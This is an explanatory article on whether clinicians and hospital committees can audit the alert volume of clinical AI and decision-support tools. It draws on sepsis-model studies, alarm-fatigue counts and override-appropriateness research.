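# Can clinicians and ethics committees audit the alert volume of clinical AI tools?

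## What is a clinical AI alert, and who is meant to check it?

Clinical decision support is software that gives a clinician warnings or advice about a particular patient during care. It usually sits inside the electronic health record, where hospital staff read notes, enter orders and see results. An alert is a message from this software meant to get a clinician to notice or do something. For example, it may warn that two drugs could interact, that a dose looks too high, or that a patient may be developing sepsis (a life-threatening response to infection). Nurses and doctors check individual alerts, and somebody in the institution is supposed to check the tool itself.

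Scientific American's *AI enters the exam room* (2026) describes one alert at St. Rose Dominican Hospital in Henderson, Nevada, as the nurse Adam Hart remembers it. An ambulance brought in an elderly woman with dangerously low blood pressure. While Hart listened to the crew's report, a sepsis flag appeared in the hospital's electronic system. The charge nurse, who runs the shift, told him to room the patient, take her vital signs and start intravenous fluids, as the protocol required. Hart examined her and found a dialysis catheter below her collarbone. Her kidneys could not clear a large volume of fluid, which might end up in her lungs. The charge nurse told him to go ahead because of the alert, and he refused. A physician who overheard the argument ordered dopamine, which raises blood pressure without adding fluid.

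This account comes from Hart, and the hospital would not comment on the case. The account also doesn't establish whether the woman had sepsis. It may be that the alert correctly flagged sepsis but the standard response to the alert was wrong for her.

Hart and the physician overrode the alert. An override means dismissing an alert or continuing without doing what it advises. It is appropriate if reviewers who look at the patient's record judge it to have been right, as they probably would here. Other overrides are plainly inappropriate. In 2013 a hospital at the University of California, San Francisco, gave a child 39 antibiotic pills at once when the correct dose was one, as the physician Robert Wachter told UCSF (2015). PSNet's *Alert Fatigue* (2019), a primer from the US patient-safety agency, puts much of the blame on colleagues' advice to the ordering physician to "just ignore the alerts."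 A simple count of overrides would treat both events the same.

### Four ways an alert arises

Many medication alerts come from a fixed rule. When a doctor orders a drug, the software compares the order with the patient's age, allergies, other drugs and the usual dose range, and shows a warning if the rule's conditions are met. *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians’ Responses* describes systems of this sort. Anyone with access to the rule can see why the alert fired.

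A risk score works differently. The most widely studied example is the Epic Sepsis Model, which the health-record company Epic sells to hospitals. According to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026), the model's second version combines 66 features of the patient's record into a score from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes. A higher score means a higher risk, but the score is not a probability. An alert appears when the score rises above a threshold chosen by the health system, so a hospital that switches the model on is also deciding how many alerts its staff will get. It cannot safely copy another hospital's threshold. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, compared four US health systems and found that the threshold needed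 to catch 60% of sepsis cases was 14 at one and 37 at another.

A generative tool uses a language model, which can read the record, including free-text notes, and write a judgement in prose. *Enhancing Physician Resilience to Generative AI* gives the example of a system that drafts a chemotherapy dose for a patient with worsening kidney function. The draft is plausible but may miss a local protocol, a recent dose change or a trend in the laboratory results. It may not be based on a written rule that the doctor can look up, so checking it properly means rereading part of the record.

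An agentic tool carries out several steps or takes actions, with or without a person's approval of each. Scientific American mentions a pilot in Utah that uses a chatbot to renew prescriptions, and systems that could adjust a patient's oxygen flow with little human input. A tool's request for approval is also an alert, since it prompts a clinician to do something. But a doctor who clicks "approve" without reading carries out the software's order, not the doctor's own, as happens when a doctor clicks past a drug warning. Approving without reading is a case of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. The charge nurse's instruction to Hart looks a little like automation bias, although a protocol that left her no choice would explain it just as well.

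### Interruptions and fatigue

An interruptive alert stops the clinician's work until someone acknowledges it. A passive alert, such as an icon or a coloured flag, does not stop work, but people can miss it. The choice matters most where an interruption could do harm. *An Accessible Clinical Decision Support System to Curtail Anesthetic Greenhouse Gases* describes a tool that UCSF built to reduce the use of anaesthetic gases that warm the climate. Its designers put a coloured notice at the side of the screen because they feared that a pop-up might appear during an emergency.

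Alert fatigue is a decline in appropriate responses to alerts, caused by too many alerts or too many irrelevant ones. For bedside monitors, it is usually called alarm fatigue. PSNet attributes it to desensitisation, in which clinicians learn to ignore warnings because most are inconsequential, and then also ignore the few that matter.

Interviews suggest that doctors respond to alerts in different ways. Newton, Bamgboje-Ayodele and colleagues (2026) interviewed 20 junior doctors in Australia for *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*. Some no longer noticed alerts. Some recognised an alert by its title or colour and cancelled it, and one compared the work to "whack-a-mole". Others read the alerts and found the effort tiring. Several dismissed familiar alerts quickly without feeling fatigued, or found even a brief glance a useful prompt. Interviews with 20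 volunteers can't show how common each pattern is, but they make it hard to treat a fast override as proof of fatigue.

A clinician may also override an alert because it is a duplicate, because they know of an exception, or because the alert is wrong, as *Hospital Digital Transformation, Nursing Data Burden, and Leadership and Governance Capacity* points out. Bates and colleagues therefore measured how often staff at a 793-bed teaching hospital overrode medication alerts, and separately assessed whether the stated reasons were appropriate.

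### How often the alert is right, and how often it is missing

Two measures describe a tool's accuracy. Positive predictive value is the share of alerts that are for patients who have the problem. Sensitivity is the share of patients with the problem for whom the tool sends an alert.

Tuttle and colleagues studied 31,951 hospitalisations at three Boston-area hospitals while the sepsis model ran in the background, with its scores hidden from clinicians. They counted a score of 25 or more as an alert. Sepsis developed in 1,049 hospitalisations, and the model flagged 650 of these in advance, a sensitivity of 62%. It also flagged about 3,800 hospitalisations in which sepsis never developed, so its positive predictive value was 14.5%, or about six false alerts for every true one.

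That calculation counts each hospitalisation once, but a clinician on the ward sees the score repeatedly during a stay. So Tuttle and colleagues also assessed the same model's predictions for the same patients hour by hour, checking each time whether sepsis followed within eight hours. Positive predictive value fell to about 4%, or 24 false alerts for every true one. The result depends on what is counted, so alert volume, the number of alerts a tool produces, means little without a unit, such as alerts per clinician per shift, per 100 orders or per patient-day.

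Raising the alert threshold reduces false alerts but leaves more patients with sepsis unflagged. A nurse who answers sepsis alerts all week will get a rough sense of how many are false, but has no way to count the patients for whom the alert should have fired and didn't.

### The clinician's view and the institution's view

Case-level oversight is a clinician's check of one alert or output for one patient. Its main advantage is that the clinician can use information that never reaches the software, such as the catheter Hart saw. Ziad Obermeyer, a health-policy researcher at Berkeley, told Scientific American that models lack much of the information that matters, such as how patients answer questions and how they walk. US regulators rely on this kind of check. According to *Artificial Intelligence and the Ethical Foundations of Cardiothoracic Surgery*, 2026 guidance from the Food and Drug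 Administration says that, for certain decision-support software outside its device rules, health professionals should be able to review the basis of a recommendation independently and not rely primarily on the software.

System-level oversight is an institution's check of how a tool performs across many patients. A reviewer with the records of 30,000 hospitalisations can find missed cases, compare results between groups of patients, and notice that a model has become less accurate since last year. An individual clinician cannot do this from their own shifts. But nobody could have learned from a table of scores and outcomes that fluids should be withheld from Hart's patient, so neither case-level nor system-level checking can replace the other.

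Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, build the same separation into a general framework for human oversight. They define oversight as one or more people deliberately monitoring a system and intervening when its risks call for it. They judge its effectiveness by whether it makes harm less likely and less severe, so having a person present is not enough. Their "real-time" layer, in which a radiologist corrects an AI-written report for one patient, is case-level oversight. Their other two layers are system-level oversight. In the "systemic" layer, a designer watches for declining accuracy and retrains the model, and in the "compliance" layer, an officer enforces regulations and contracts.

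The layers depend on one another for information. In the framework's radiology example, software flags possible bleeding on head scans. A radiologist who finds a false flag overrides it and reports it. A clinical safety officer looks for a pattern in the reports, and a governance committee may then restrict the tool to certain patients. If the radiologist overrides the flag without reporting it, that patient is safe but the tool stays in use unchanged.

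### Four committees

In most hospitals the system-level check falls to a committee, and "the committee approved it" can mean several quite different things.

A clinical ethics committee advises on ethical questions in patient care and policy. In its code of ethics, the American Medical Association says these committees should be advisors and educators rather than decision makers (*Ethics Committees in Health Care Institutions*, 2022). Doctors and administrators need not accept a committee's recommendations, but they should explain their reasoning when they reject one in an individual case. A committee that follows this model can help write a hospital's policy on alerts but cannot order anyone to switch an alert off.

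A research ethics committee approves and oversees studies on people. In the United States it is called an institutional review board, and Hosseini, Eisenman and colleagues (2026), in *Guidelines needed for the use of AI*, describe it as one of three bodies that review research proposals. Its approval of a study on an AI tool does not amount to approval of the tool's use in care. Review boards at all four health systems approved Wong and colleagues' study of the sepsis model as research on patient data, but the hospitals had put the model into service as part of ordinary care. At another hospital, which was introducing a language-model tool for its records, the ethics committee classed the project as a "practice study", which let it go live without a formal trial protocol. The hospital's medical leadership made the decision to deploy the tool, according to *Implementation of large language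 models in electronic health records*.

An AI governance committee approves and monitors AI tools and can withdraw them. The literature review *Advancing healthcare AI governance through a comprehensive maturity model* found broad support for a committee that includes clinicians, data scientists, ethical and legal experts and patient representatives, and that oversees a tool from selection through monitoring. *Operationalizing AI-Enabled Cardiovascular Biomarkers* proposes that the committee set its monitoring criteria before launch, including a rise in false positives and clinically important missed cases. Hospitals vary in how far they follow these recommendations. The Joint Commission, which accredits US hospitals, now offers a certification for responsible use of AI, but the certification is voluntary and does not certify individual tools, according to Healthcare Innovation's *CHAI Releases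 AI Governance Playbooks; Joint Commission Launches Certification*.

Hospitals had decision-support committees before the current interest in AI. In 2012, *Recommended practices for computerized clinical decision support and knowledge management* reported several layers of them at the more experienced hospital sites. These committees deal directly with alerts. At NYU Langone Health in New York, the committee follows an alert from the first request to monitoring after launch, and can track whether the alert's owners have reviewed how often it fires (*Giving Your Electronic Health Record a Checkup After COVID-19*). At another organisation, a subcommittee decides on requests for new interruptive alerts, and whoever proposed an alert reports back on its value within three months (*A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts*).

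A sepsis model that produces pop-ups plausibly falls under both the AI committee and the decision-support committee. Each committee may assume the other is monitoring the model unless the hospital has said which of them can turn it off.

### What an overseer needs

Auditing alert volume means counting a tool's alerts, judging a sample of those alerts and of the cases it did not flag, and acting on the result. Gaube and colleagues' framework helps to specify what overseers need for this. To monitor a system, they need the relevant information and must be able to notice signs of trouble in it and interpret them correctly. To intervene, they need the skill, willingness and permission to act, and an action that is feasible given its cost and effort.

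For a hospital these requirements come down to three conditions:

- **Access to data.** The auditor can see the alerts, the responses to them and what happened to the patients, including patients for whom no alert fired.
- **Enough time and expertise.** Someone qualified can read the sampled records and judge them, at the rate the tool produces work.
- **Authority.** The auditor can change or stop the tool, or can oblige someone else to.

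The conceptual framework grew out of a 2025 research seminar. Its developers tried it by filling in a template for four fields, including medical diagnostics, and report that this clarified who was responsible for what. They did not measure whether harm fell. The framework is a reasonable checklist for finding gaps in an oversight arrangement, but it is weaker evidence that a complete arrangement will work.

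Authority is the condition that most often appears to be met on paper. Hart had the information and the expertise but needed a physician's order to settle the matter. Melissa Beebe, an oncology nurse at UC Davis in Sacramento, was sure that a sepsis alert had failed to account for her patient's leukaemia. Hospital rules still required her to follow the protocol unless a physician approved the override, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Nurses vs. AI*. Gaube and colleagues warn about making people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means to do it.

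In another case, Beebe's hospital, UC Davis Health, was able to test a tool before deciding whether to adopt it. For about a year, it piloted BioButton alongside its existing monitors. The chest sensor tracked vital signs and sent nurses alerts that Beebe found vague. Beebe told Scientific American that nurses recognised the sickest patients sooner than the device did. The hospital said the alerts offered no clear advantage over current monitoring and decided not to adopt the sensor.

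## How many alerts do these systems produce, and why so many?

In *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices* (2014), Drew, Harris and colleagues recorded all 2,558,760 alarms that bedside monitors produced in five intensive care units at UCSF in March 2013. Most were silent text messages on a screen, but 381,560 were audible, or 187 per bed per day. A nurse with two patients on a 12-hour shift would have had about 187 audible alarms. Four nurse researchers checked 12,671 alarms for abnormal heart rhythms against the stored recordings and judged 88.8% of them false. Even among the 168 true alarms for ventricular tachycardia, a fast and potentially fatal rhythm, 93% were for episodes too short to need treatment.

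A later UCSF count covers only low-oxygen alarms. Wendy Horton, a senior executive there, wrote in Becker's Hospital Review that continuous oxygen monitors had been producing 58 of these alarms per patient per day, or one every 25 minutes, when the limit was 92% oxygen saturation. UCSF has since tried lowering the limit.

Medication alerts come in smaller numbers, but each one concerns a particular prescription and takes some reading. In the last three months of 2024, 73 pharmacists at nine outpatient pharmacies in one US health system overrode 93,010 alerts. That is about 1,270 each, or roughly 20 a day for a pharmacist working five days a week. The total volume was higher, because the count leaves out alerts that led a pharmacist to change the prescription. Most prescription reviews that produced any alerts had one or two, but one had 89.

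For predictive scores, the best counts come from the first version of the Epic Sepsis Model. At the University of Michigan in 2018 and 2019, it flagged 18 of every 100 hospitalisations. Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021) found in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* that the same version, at the same threshold, flagged about 9 of every 100 patients per day in the weeks before the hospitals' first COVID-19 cases. The daily figure may well represent more alerts, even though it is half the size, because a patient who stays five days can count five times in it and only once in the Michigan figure.

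### Why the counts can't be ranked

The figure of 187 for an intensive care bed covers every audible alarm, while the 58 for a patient on an oxygen monitor covers only one type, so the two don't show that the bed is three times as noisy. What a count includes matters as much as its denominator. If Drew and colleagues had also counted silent messages, their figure would have been nearly seven times higher.

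Medication alerts have the same problem. *The Overriding of Computerized Physician Order Entry (CPOE) Drug Safety Alerts* reports 11,350 high-priority "red" alerts on about 176,600 orders, or 6.4 per 100 orders. We can't compare that rate with 1,270 alerts per pharmacist per quarter without knowing how many orders each person handled. A rate per 100 orders is a good way to judge whether a rule is too sensitive, but it is a poor measure of workload, because a doctor who writes 200 orders in a shift gets ten times as many alerts as one who writes 20. Alerts per clinician per shift is the natural unit for studying fatigue, and none of these studies measured it directly.

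### What sets the number

A tool's alert volume depends first on how many patients it scores and how often. A model that runs every 15 minutes makes 96 predictions per patient per day, and each one can cross the alert threshold. Wong and colleagues studied the second version of the sepsis model at four health systems. The median patient had 93 predictions at the University of Michigan and 11 at MetroHealth in Cleveland, where most visits lasted only a few hours.

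The choice of threshold can greatly affect the number of alerts, particularly when the threshold is close to ordinary values. *Assessment of Remote Vital Sign Monitoring and Alarms* tested different limits on data from patients receiving hospital-level care at home. Raising the low-oxygen limit from 91% to 92% increased the number of time windows with an alarm by about a third. Lowering the limit for fast breathing from 25 breaths a minute to 20 more than doubled that number. These patients typically took about 19 breaths a minute, so a limit of 20 triggers alarms for many who are breathing as they usually do.

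Raising the alert threshold reduces flags but misses more patients with sepsis. In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) ran the second version of the Epic model silently on 198,494 hospital encounters, including emergency visits, at Mass General Brigham in Massachusetts. About 29 of every 1,000 encounters involved sepsis. A threshold of 9 flagged 212 encounters per 1,000 and caught 24 of the 29 cases. A higher threshold caught 60% of cases, or about 18, with a positive predictive value of 20%, which implies about 88 flagged encounters. Raising the threshold would therefore avoid about 120 flags per 1,000 encounters but miss six or seven more patients with sepsis, and whether that is worthwhile is a value judgment.

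Fixed rules have no score to adjust, but their conditions also determine how many alerts a system produces. The pharmacy software behind the 93,010 overrides warned of duplicate therapy whenever a patient had two active prescriptions from the same class of drugs, and it treated expired prescriptions as active. Duplicate-therapy warnings made up 36% of the overridden alerts, and warnings about food made up another 29%. Only 7% warned of severe drug interactions, though most people would consider such warnings the purpose of the system.

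Hospitals often choose these settings themselves. The manufacturer of UCSF's bedside monitors had set atrial fibrillation, a common irregular heart rhythm, to produce a silent message. UCSF changed it to a beep, and Drew and colleagues list persistent atrial fibrillation among the causes of excessive alarms. UCSF also made some alarms less intrusive than the factory settings.

Finally, a hospital can suppress repeats, for example by silencing a patient's sepsis alerts for eight hours after the first. This substantially reduced the number of alerts in the four-system study, but most of the remaining alerts were still false. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated the same eight-hour silence, the model also became worse at separating patients who were about to develop sepsis from those who were not. Its hour-by-hour score fell from 0.62 to 0.53, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.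 Their explanation is that patients who eventually develop sepsis often trigger an early false alert, which then silences a later alert that would have been timely.

### A worked example

In 2021 Karandeep Singh and colleagues at the University of Michigan published a test of the Epic model's first version on 38,455 hospitalisations, 2,552 of which involved sepsis. The model sent alerts for 6,971 hospitalisations, including 843 of the sepsis cases, and missed the other 1,709. It flagged 33% of hospitalisations with sepsis and 17% of those without it.

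The table shows these results per 1,000 hospitalisations, then repeats the calculation for a hospital where sepsis is half as common but the model's two error rates are the same.

| Per 1,000 hospitalisations | Michigan, 2018–19 | Sepsis half as common |
|---|---|---|
| With sepsis | 66 | 33 |
| With an alert | 181 | 176 |
| True alerts | 22 | 11 |
| False alerts | 159 | 165 |
| Missed sepsis cases | 44 | 22 |
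| Positive predictive value | 12% | 6% |

Halving the number of patients with sepsis barely changes the number of alerts, because nearly all alerts come from the much larger group of patients without sepsis. Staff at the second hospital would do almost the same work and find half as many cases. A hospital can therefore infer very little from alert volume about how much disease the tool is finding.

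Singh said staff would have to evaluate eight patients to find each case of sepsis, even if they responded only to the first alert, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. The journal first printed this figure as 15 and corrected it to 8 in *Errors in Table 2 and Results* (2021). The figure may overstate the model's usefulness, because clinicians had already recognised many of the true cases. Only 183 of the patients it identified had sepsis and had not received timely antibiotics, which is one potentially useful alert for every 38 patients flagged.

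Epic had reported accuracy of 0.76 to 0.83 on the scale described above, while the Michigan researchers found 0.63. Singh attributed the gap to how sepsis was defined. Epic had used billing codes to decide who had sepsis and dated its onset from the moment a clinician intervened, which partly trains a model to predict what doctors have already noticed.

Error rates often vary between patient groups, although assuming they stay the same simplifies the arithmetic. In Tuttle and colleagues' data, sepsis was ten times as common in patients over 69 as in those under 34, yet positive predictive value was lower in the older group, at 14% against 23%. The model wrongly flagged about a third of older patients without sepsis and under 1% of younger ones. Older patients probably have more of the abnormal results that raise a score, whatever the cause. The same model at the same threshold would therefore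 produce very different numbers of alerts on a geriatric ward and a maternity ward.

When a condition is very rare, though, even a low error rate produces far more false alerts than true ones. TechTarget's *Epic's pediatric sepsis model misses two-thirds of ED cases* (2026) describes a test of Epic's separate model for children at eight New York emergency departments. There were 189 sepsis cases in 166,943 visits, about one in 880. The model's positive predictive value was 3%, and it identified 36% of the cases. Epic replied that the researchers had used a different definition of sepsis from the model's, and pointed to an Atlanta hospital where children with sepsis got fluids faster after the hospital introduced the model.

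### Newer versions of the sepsis model

The 2021 result concerns software that Epic has since replaced, so it would be unfair to apply it to the current product. Epic released the second version in 2022 and lets each hospital retrain it on local patients. Wong and colleagues compared the two versions on the same 227,091 encounters, at thresholds that caught 60% of sepsis cases. The new version was better at every site, with a positive predictive value of 13% to 26%, depending on the health system, compared with 7% to 14% for the old one.

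Even so, a better model does not necessarily produce fewer alerts. The four-system results imply that, at 60% sensitivity, the new version flagged about 190 of every 1,000 encounters at Michigan and about 50 at MetroHealth. Michigan's figure is close to the older model's 181, although the two studies covered different mixes of patients and defined sepsis differently. The new version seems to have caught a larger share of cases there, 60% instead of a third, with about the same number of flags.

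The results are also worse when alerts are judged on whether sepsis follows soon. Wong and colleagues calculated that a health system would have to manage or silence 21 to 35 alerts for each case of sepsis within 12 hours. Dutta and colleagues found that positive predictive value never exceeded 50%, even at thresholds so high that few patients reached them. It also depended on the definition of sepsis. Under three standard definitions, sepsis occurred in 2.9%, 2.0% or 1.2% of the same encounters, so two hospitals could report different false-alert rates for identical alerts.

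A meta-analysis covered by TechTarget's *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance* put the sepsis model's average score at 0.65, compared with the 0.82 to 0.92 that Wong and colleagues found for the second version. Epic objected that most of the pooled studies tested first-generation models. The objection is reasonable, but in August 2025 Epic counted more than 100 organisations still using the original version and 95 using the second.

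### More alerts from an unchanged tool

Alert volume can rise sharply even when nobody changes the software. The 24-hospital study by Wong and colleagues followed the first version of the sepsis model from November 2019 to April 2020, with a fixed threshold of 6 and at most one alert per patient per day. For eight weeks before the hospitals' first COVID-19 cases, their combined total stayed between about 860 and 980 alerts a day.

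Between the third week before the first COVID-19 case and the third week after it, the number of patients fell by 35%, from 10,159 to 6,634, while daily alerts rose by 43%, from 953 to 1,363. Two weeks later, there were more than 1,500 alerts a day. Hospitals had cancelled elective surgery, so the remaining patients were sicker on average, and many had COVID-19, which a model trained before the pandemic can misclassify as sepsis.

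The 43% figure understates the change a nurse would have noticed. The share of patients with an alert each day rose from 9% to 21%, so a nurse with the same number of patients would have received more than twice as many alerts. Nurses at the University of Michigan complained of overalerting, and the hospital paused the alerts in April 2020.

The researchers did not test whether the extra alerts were accurate. Some may have been, but the workload would still have been unmanageable. The usual response to a sepsis alert also assumes a bacterial infection, and COVID-19 is viral. A hospital that measured its alert volume only each January would have missed the whole episode.

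### How separately approved tools add up

Hospitals usually evaluate each new tool separately, but clinicians receive alerts from all of them. Suppose a hospital uses five tools, each for a different condition, and each wrongly flags 5% of the patients who don't have its condition. Each tool looks acceptable on its own, but if their errors were unrelated, about 23% of patients with none of the five conditions would get at least one false alert.

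The tools' errors are probably related, because the tools use much of the same data. RWJBarnabas Health in New Jersey uses another Epic score, the Deterioration Index, in 11 hospitals. It identifies patients who are getting worse for any reason, recalculates every 15 minutes from vital signs, laboratory results and nursing assessments, and alerts a rapid response team. The sepsis model uses the same three kinds of data. At a hospital running both, one patient with a fast pulse and an abnormal blood test could easily set off two alerts, perhaps to different people. The second score can still be useful. Becker's Hospital Review's *RWJBarnabas Health AI system cuts patient deaths by 18%* (2026) reports that the death rate among high-risk patients fell from 23.1% to 18.6% after the Deterioration Index was introduced, as rapid response calls increased. But the two tools' alert volumes are approved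 separately, even though the alerts can concern the same few patients and go to the same nurses.

Bridi, Louro and da Silva (2014), in *Clinical Alarms in intensive care*, counted 426 alarms in 40 hours of observation in a coronary unit. Monitors produced 227 of them, and infusion pumps, ventilators and other machines produced the remaining 199, so a review of the monitors alone would have missed nearly half.

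Khan and Schnipper (2026), in *Qualitative Study of Inpatient Hospital Medicine Interruptive Alerts and Clinical Decision Support*, cite an estimate of about 100 health-record alerts per critical-care patient per day, spread across the staff. They also cite one academic health system where inpatient interruptive alerts appeared 53,106 times a month and took up about 71 hours of clinicians' time. That is roughly five seconds per alert, which helps explain why any single new alert seems like a small burden.

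Khan and Schnipper also interviewed 22 people at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston, seven of whom helped to govern, design or maintain alerts. These seven described strong pressure to add alerts. Some colleagues feared that without a pop-up a clinician would miss something, leading to a safety incident or a citation from the hospital's accreditor. One clinical lead said people always pick a computer fix because changing how staff work is hard. The committees had become reluctant to approve new interruptive alerts, but they seldom changed or retired old ones.

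The incentive these seven people describe is plausible, though seven people at one hospital are weak evidence about hospitals in general. A missed case leads to an investigation and a demand that it never happen again. One more false alert takes somebody five seconds, so no one has a reason to ask for its removal.

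## What does a high override rate show?

Electronic health records log what clinicians do with each alert, so a hospital can easily find out how often they dismiss one. Most drug-interaction alerts come from fixed rules, and clinicians usually override them. *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance* (O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed, 2025) reviewed 44 studies and estimated an average override rate of 79.8%. The 95% confidence interval for that average runs from 73.0% to 86.7%, while rates in individual studies ranged from 55.4% to 95.7%. *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Alanazi, Alalawi and Aldosari, 2023) reports that doctors at a hospital in Medina, Saudi Arabia, overrode 92.2% of 7,098 interaction alerts in 2020.

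The preprint by O'Sullivan and colleagues also gives a much wider range. Depending on the study, reviewers judged anywhere from 3.2% to over 90% of overrides inappropriate. So doctors at a hospital with an 80% override rate could be nearly always right or nearly always wrong to dismiss alerts.

The count of overrides can itself be too low. *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses* found that many doctors who appeared to have obeyed an alert had prescribed the same thing again later. The log showed a cancelled order, but the patient still got the drug. The study therefore counted an identical prescription within 48 hours as an override. A hospital that doesn't do this will report a lower override rate for the same behaviour.

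### Two hospitals with the same override rate

Clinicians are right to dismiss some alerts. *Determining Inappropriate Medication Alerts from “Inaccurate Warning” Overrides* (Rehr, Wong and colleagues, 2018) describes a patient whose record listed an allergy to heparin, a blood thinner. The allergy entry included saline as an ingredient, so an order for saline with potassium chloride set off an allergy alert. In another case, somebody had recorded a seafood allergy as an iodine allergy, and the software warned against amiodarone, a heart drug that contains iodine. In the log, dismissing either alert looks the same as dismissing a correct warning.

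The table shows two invented hospitals, each with 1,000 alerts and a 90% override rate. An alert is "warranted" here if a reviewer with the patient's record would say the doctor should have followed it.

| Per 1,000 alerts | Hospital A | Hospital B |
|---|---|---|
| Warranted alerts | 80 | 600 |
| Warranted alerts overridden | 4 | 510 |
| Unwarranted alerts | 920 | 400 |
| Unwarranted alerts overridden | 896 | 390 |
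| All overrides | 900 | 900 |
| Share of overrides that were appropriate | 99.6% | 43% |

Doctors at Hospital A are doing well with bad software. They find 76 of the 80 warranted alerts among more than 900 useless ones, and the hospital should fix or remove the rules that produce the useless alerts. Hospital B has much better software, but its doctors dismiss 85% of the warnings they should follow. If Hospital B switched alerts off because of its override rate, most of the alerts it lost would be good ones.

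A target for the override rate would not help either invented hospital. Some experts have suggested that clinicians should accept at least 60% of alerts, but Rehr and colleagues note that this figure is based on opinion and that no threshold has been established. Both hospitals would miss the 60% target by the same margin, but for opposite reasons.

### How reviewers judge an override

Someone has to read patients' records to tell the two hospitals apart. Rehr and colleagues did this for overrides in six intensive care units at a large academic hospital. A clinical pharmacist and a research assistant separately reviewed each case against criteria set in advance, and a physician with expertise in medication safety settled disagreements.

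The reviewers generally called an override inappropriate if the alert was accurate, relevant to the patient and concerned something that could cause harm. They also had specific criteria for each type of alert. Overriding an allergy alert was inappropriate if the patient really had the allergy, the reaction involved the immune system, the patient had not tolerated the drug since, and nobody was deliberately desensitising the patient to it. For a kidney alert, the reviewers checked whether the patient had reduced kidney function and whether the doctor had adjusted the dose for it.

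The two reviewers agreed 94% of the time. Their kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was 0.87, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Poly, Islam and colleagues (2020) reviewed 23 such studies in *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* and found kappas between 0.79 and 0.97. That is very good agreement for a clinical judgement. It shows that two trained people can apply one set of criteria consistently, but another team using different criteria could still reach a different answer.

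One of the largest of these studies covers outpatient prescribing. Karen Nanji of Massachusetts General Hospital and colleagues looked at 157,483 alerts on about two million medication orders. Clinicians overrode 82,889 of the alerts, or 53%, and about half of the overrides were appropriate, according to HealthExec's *Study: Providers override half of CDS alerts*. The averages conceal large differences between types of alert, which Poly and colleagues set out:

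| Type of alert (outpatients) | Overridden | Overrides judged appropriate |
|---|---|---|
| Patient allergy | 77% | 92% |
| Kidney function | 78% | 12% |
| Patient's age | 79% | 39% |
| Substitute from the approved drug list | 85% | 57% |
| Drug interaction | 60% | 12% |
| Duplicate drug | 29% | 82% |

The problem with the two invented hospitals also occurred within one real system. Clinicians there overrode allergy alerts and kidney alerts at almost exactly the same rate, but reviewers thought about nine in ten of the allergy overrides were right and about nine in ten of the kidney overrides were wrong.

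Nanji also led the inpatient study at the 793-bed teaching hospital, with Bates as a co-author, and found similar results. Staff overrode 73.3% of allergy, interaction and duplicate-drug alerts. About 60% of all the overrides were appropriate, but the rate was 98% for duplicate drugs, 96.5% for allergies and only 2.2% for kidney-related substitutions.

### Where the reviewers disagree

The evidence is strongest for allergy alerts. In the review by Poly and colleagues, every study that judged allergy overrides separately found at least 83% of them appropriate. A hospital with a very high override rate for allergy alerts probably has a problem with its allergy lists. Doctors seldom correct an entry, even when they know it is wrong. In the intensive care units that Rehr and colleagues studied, doctors dismissed 48 allergy alerts as inaccurate, and reviewers agreed with 40 of those dismissals.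 Staff amended only one of the allergy entries during the patient's stay, so the others could set off the same alert again.

The evidence on drug-interaction alerts is much less settled. In Nanji's outpatient study, reviewers judged 12% of interaction overrides appropriate. In *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* (Slight, Seger and colleagues, 2013), the figure was 68.2% for primary-care practices affiliated with two Harvard teaching hospitals, over the same three years. Several researchers worked on both studies. The samples differed, since Slight's team reviewed eight overrides from each of the 62 clinicians who overrode most often, but one would expect that to lower the share judged appropriate. Much of the gap probably comes from what each team counted as appropriate.

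The number of overrides judged inappropriate depends heavily on how reviewers treat small risks. Rehr and colleagues counted an interaction override as inappropriate if the drug combination put the patient at risk of the harm, however rare that harm was. Under this rule, all 15 interaction overrides in their sample were inappropriate. Most involved pairs of drugs that can disturb the heart's rhythm, and the researchers acknowledge that doctors may have discounted the warnings because intensive care patients are already closely observed. A doctor who considers how likely the harm is and a reviewer who considers whether it is possible will disagree about many of these cases, even if both are careful.

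Poly and colleagues report that the share of interaction overrides that were appropriate ranges from 0% upwards. The 0% comes from those 15 cases, in all of which the doctor had chosen the reason "Inaccurate warning". Doctors chose that reason for 1% of all overrides in those units, so we can infer very little from this sample about interaction overrides in general. Without it, the lowest figure in the review is 12%, from Nanji's outpatients, and the highest is 84%, from an intensive care unit.

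Kidney alerts vary as much, from the 2.2% in Nanji's inpatient study to 87.5% in another intensive care study. In *Understanding physicians' behavior toward alerts about nephrotoxic medications in outpatients*, prescribers overrode 78.2% of 4,120 kidney alerts, and reviewers found 29.4% of a sample of 289 overrides appropriate. Most of the appropriate overrides involved a temporary dip in the patient's kidney function below the drug's threshold. Forty of the 584 prescribers set off almost half of the alerts and overrode 90.5% of them, while the others overrode 70% on average. These figures don't establish whether seeing more alerts made those 40 more dismissive, but a single rate for the whole organisation would have hidden the difference.

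### Do inappropriate overrides harm patients?

If reviewers judge overrides accurately, patients should do worse after the ones they call inappropriate. The main evidence comes from a 2018 intensive care study led by Adrian Wong (not the Wong of the sepsis studies), which compared adverse drug events, meaning harm from a medicine, after appropriate and inappropriate overrides. Poly and colleagues' summary of the results gives 16.5 potential or definite events per 100 inappropriate overrides and 2.7 per 100 appropriate ones. The odds of an event were about six times higher after an inappropriate override, and patients stayed in intensive care about two days longer.

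The gap appeared for every type of alert, but its size varied. Kidney alerts had 30.8 events against none. Dose alerts had 17.6 against 11.1, so even overrides that reviewers approved were often followed by events.

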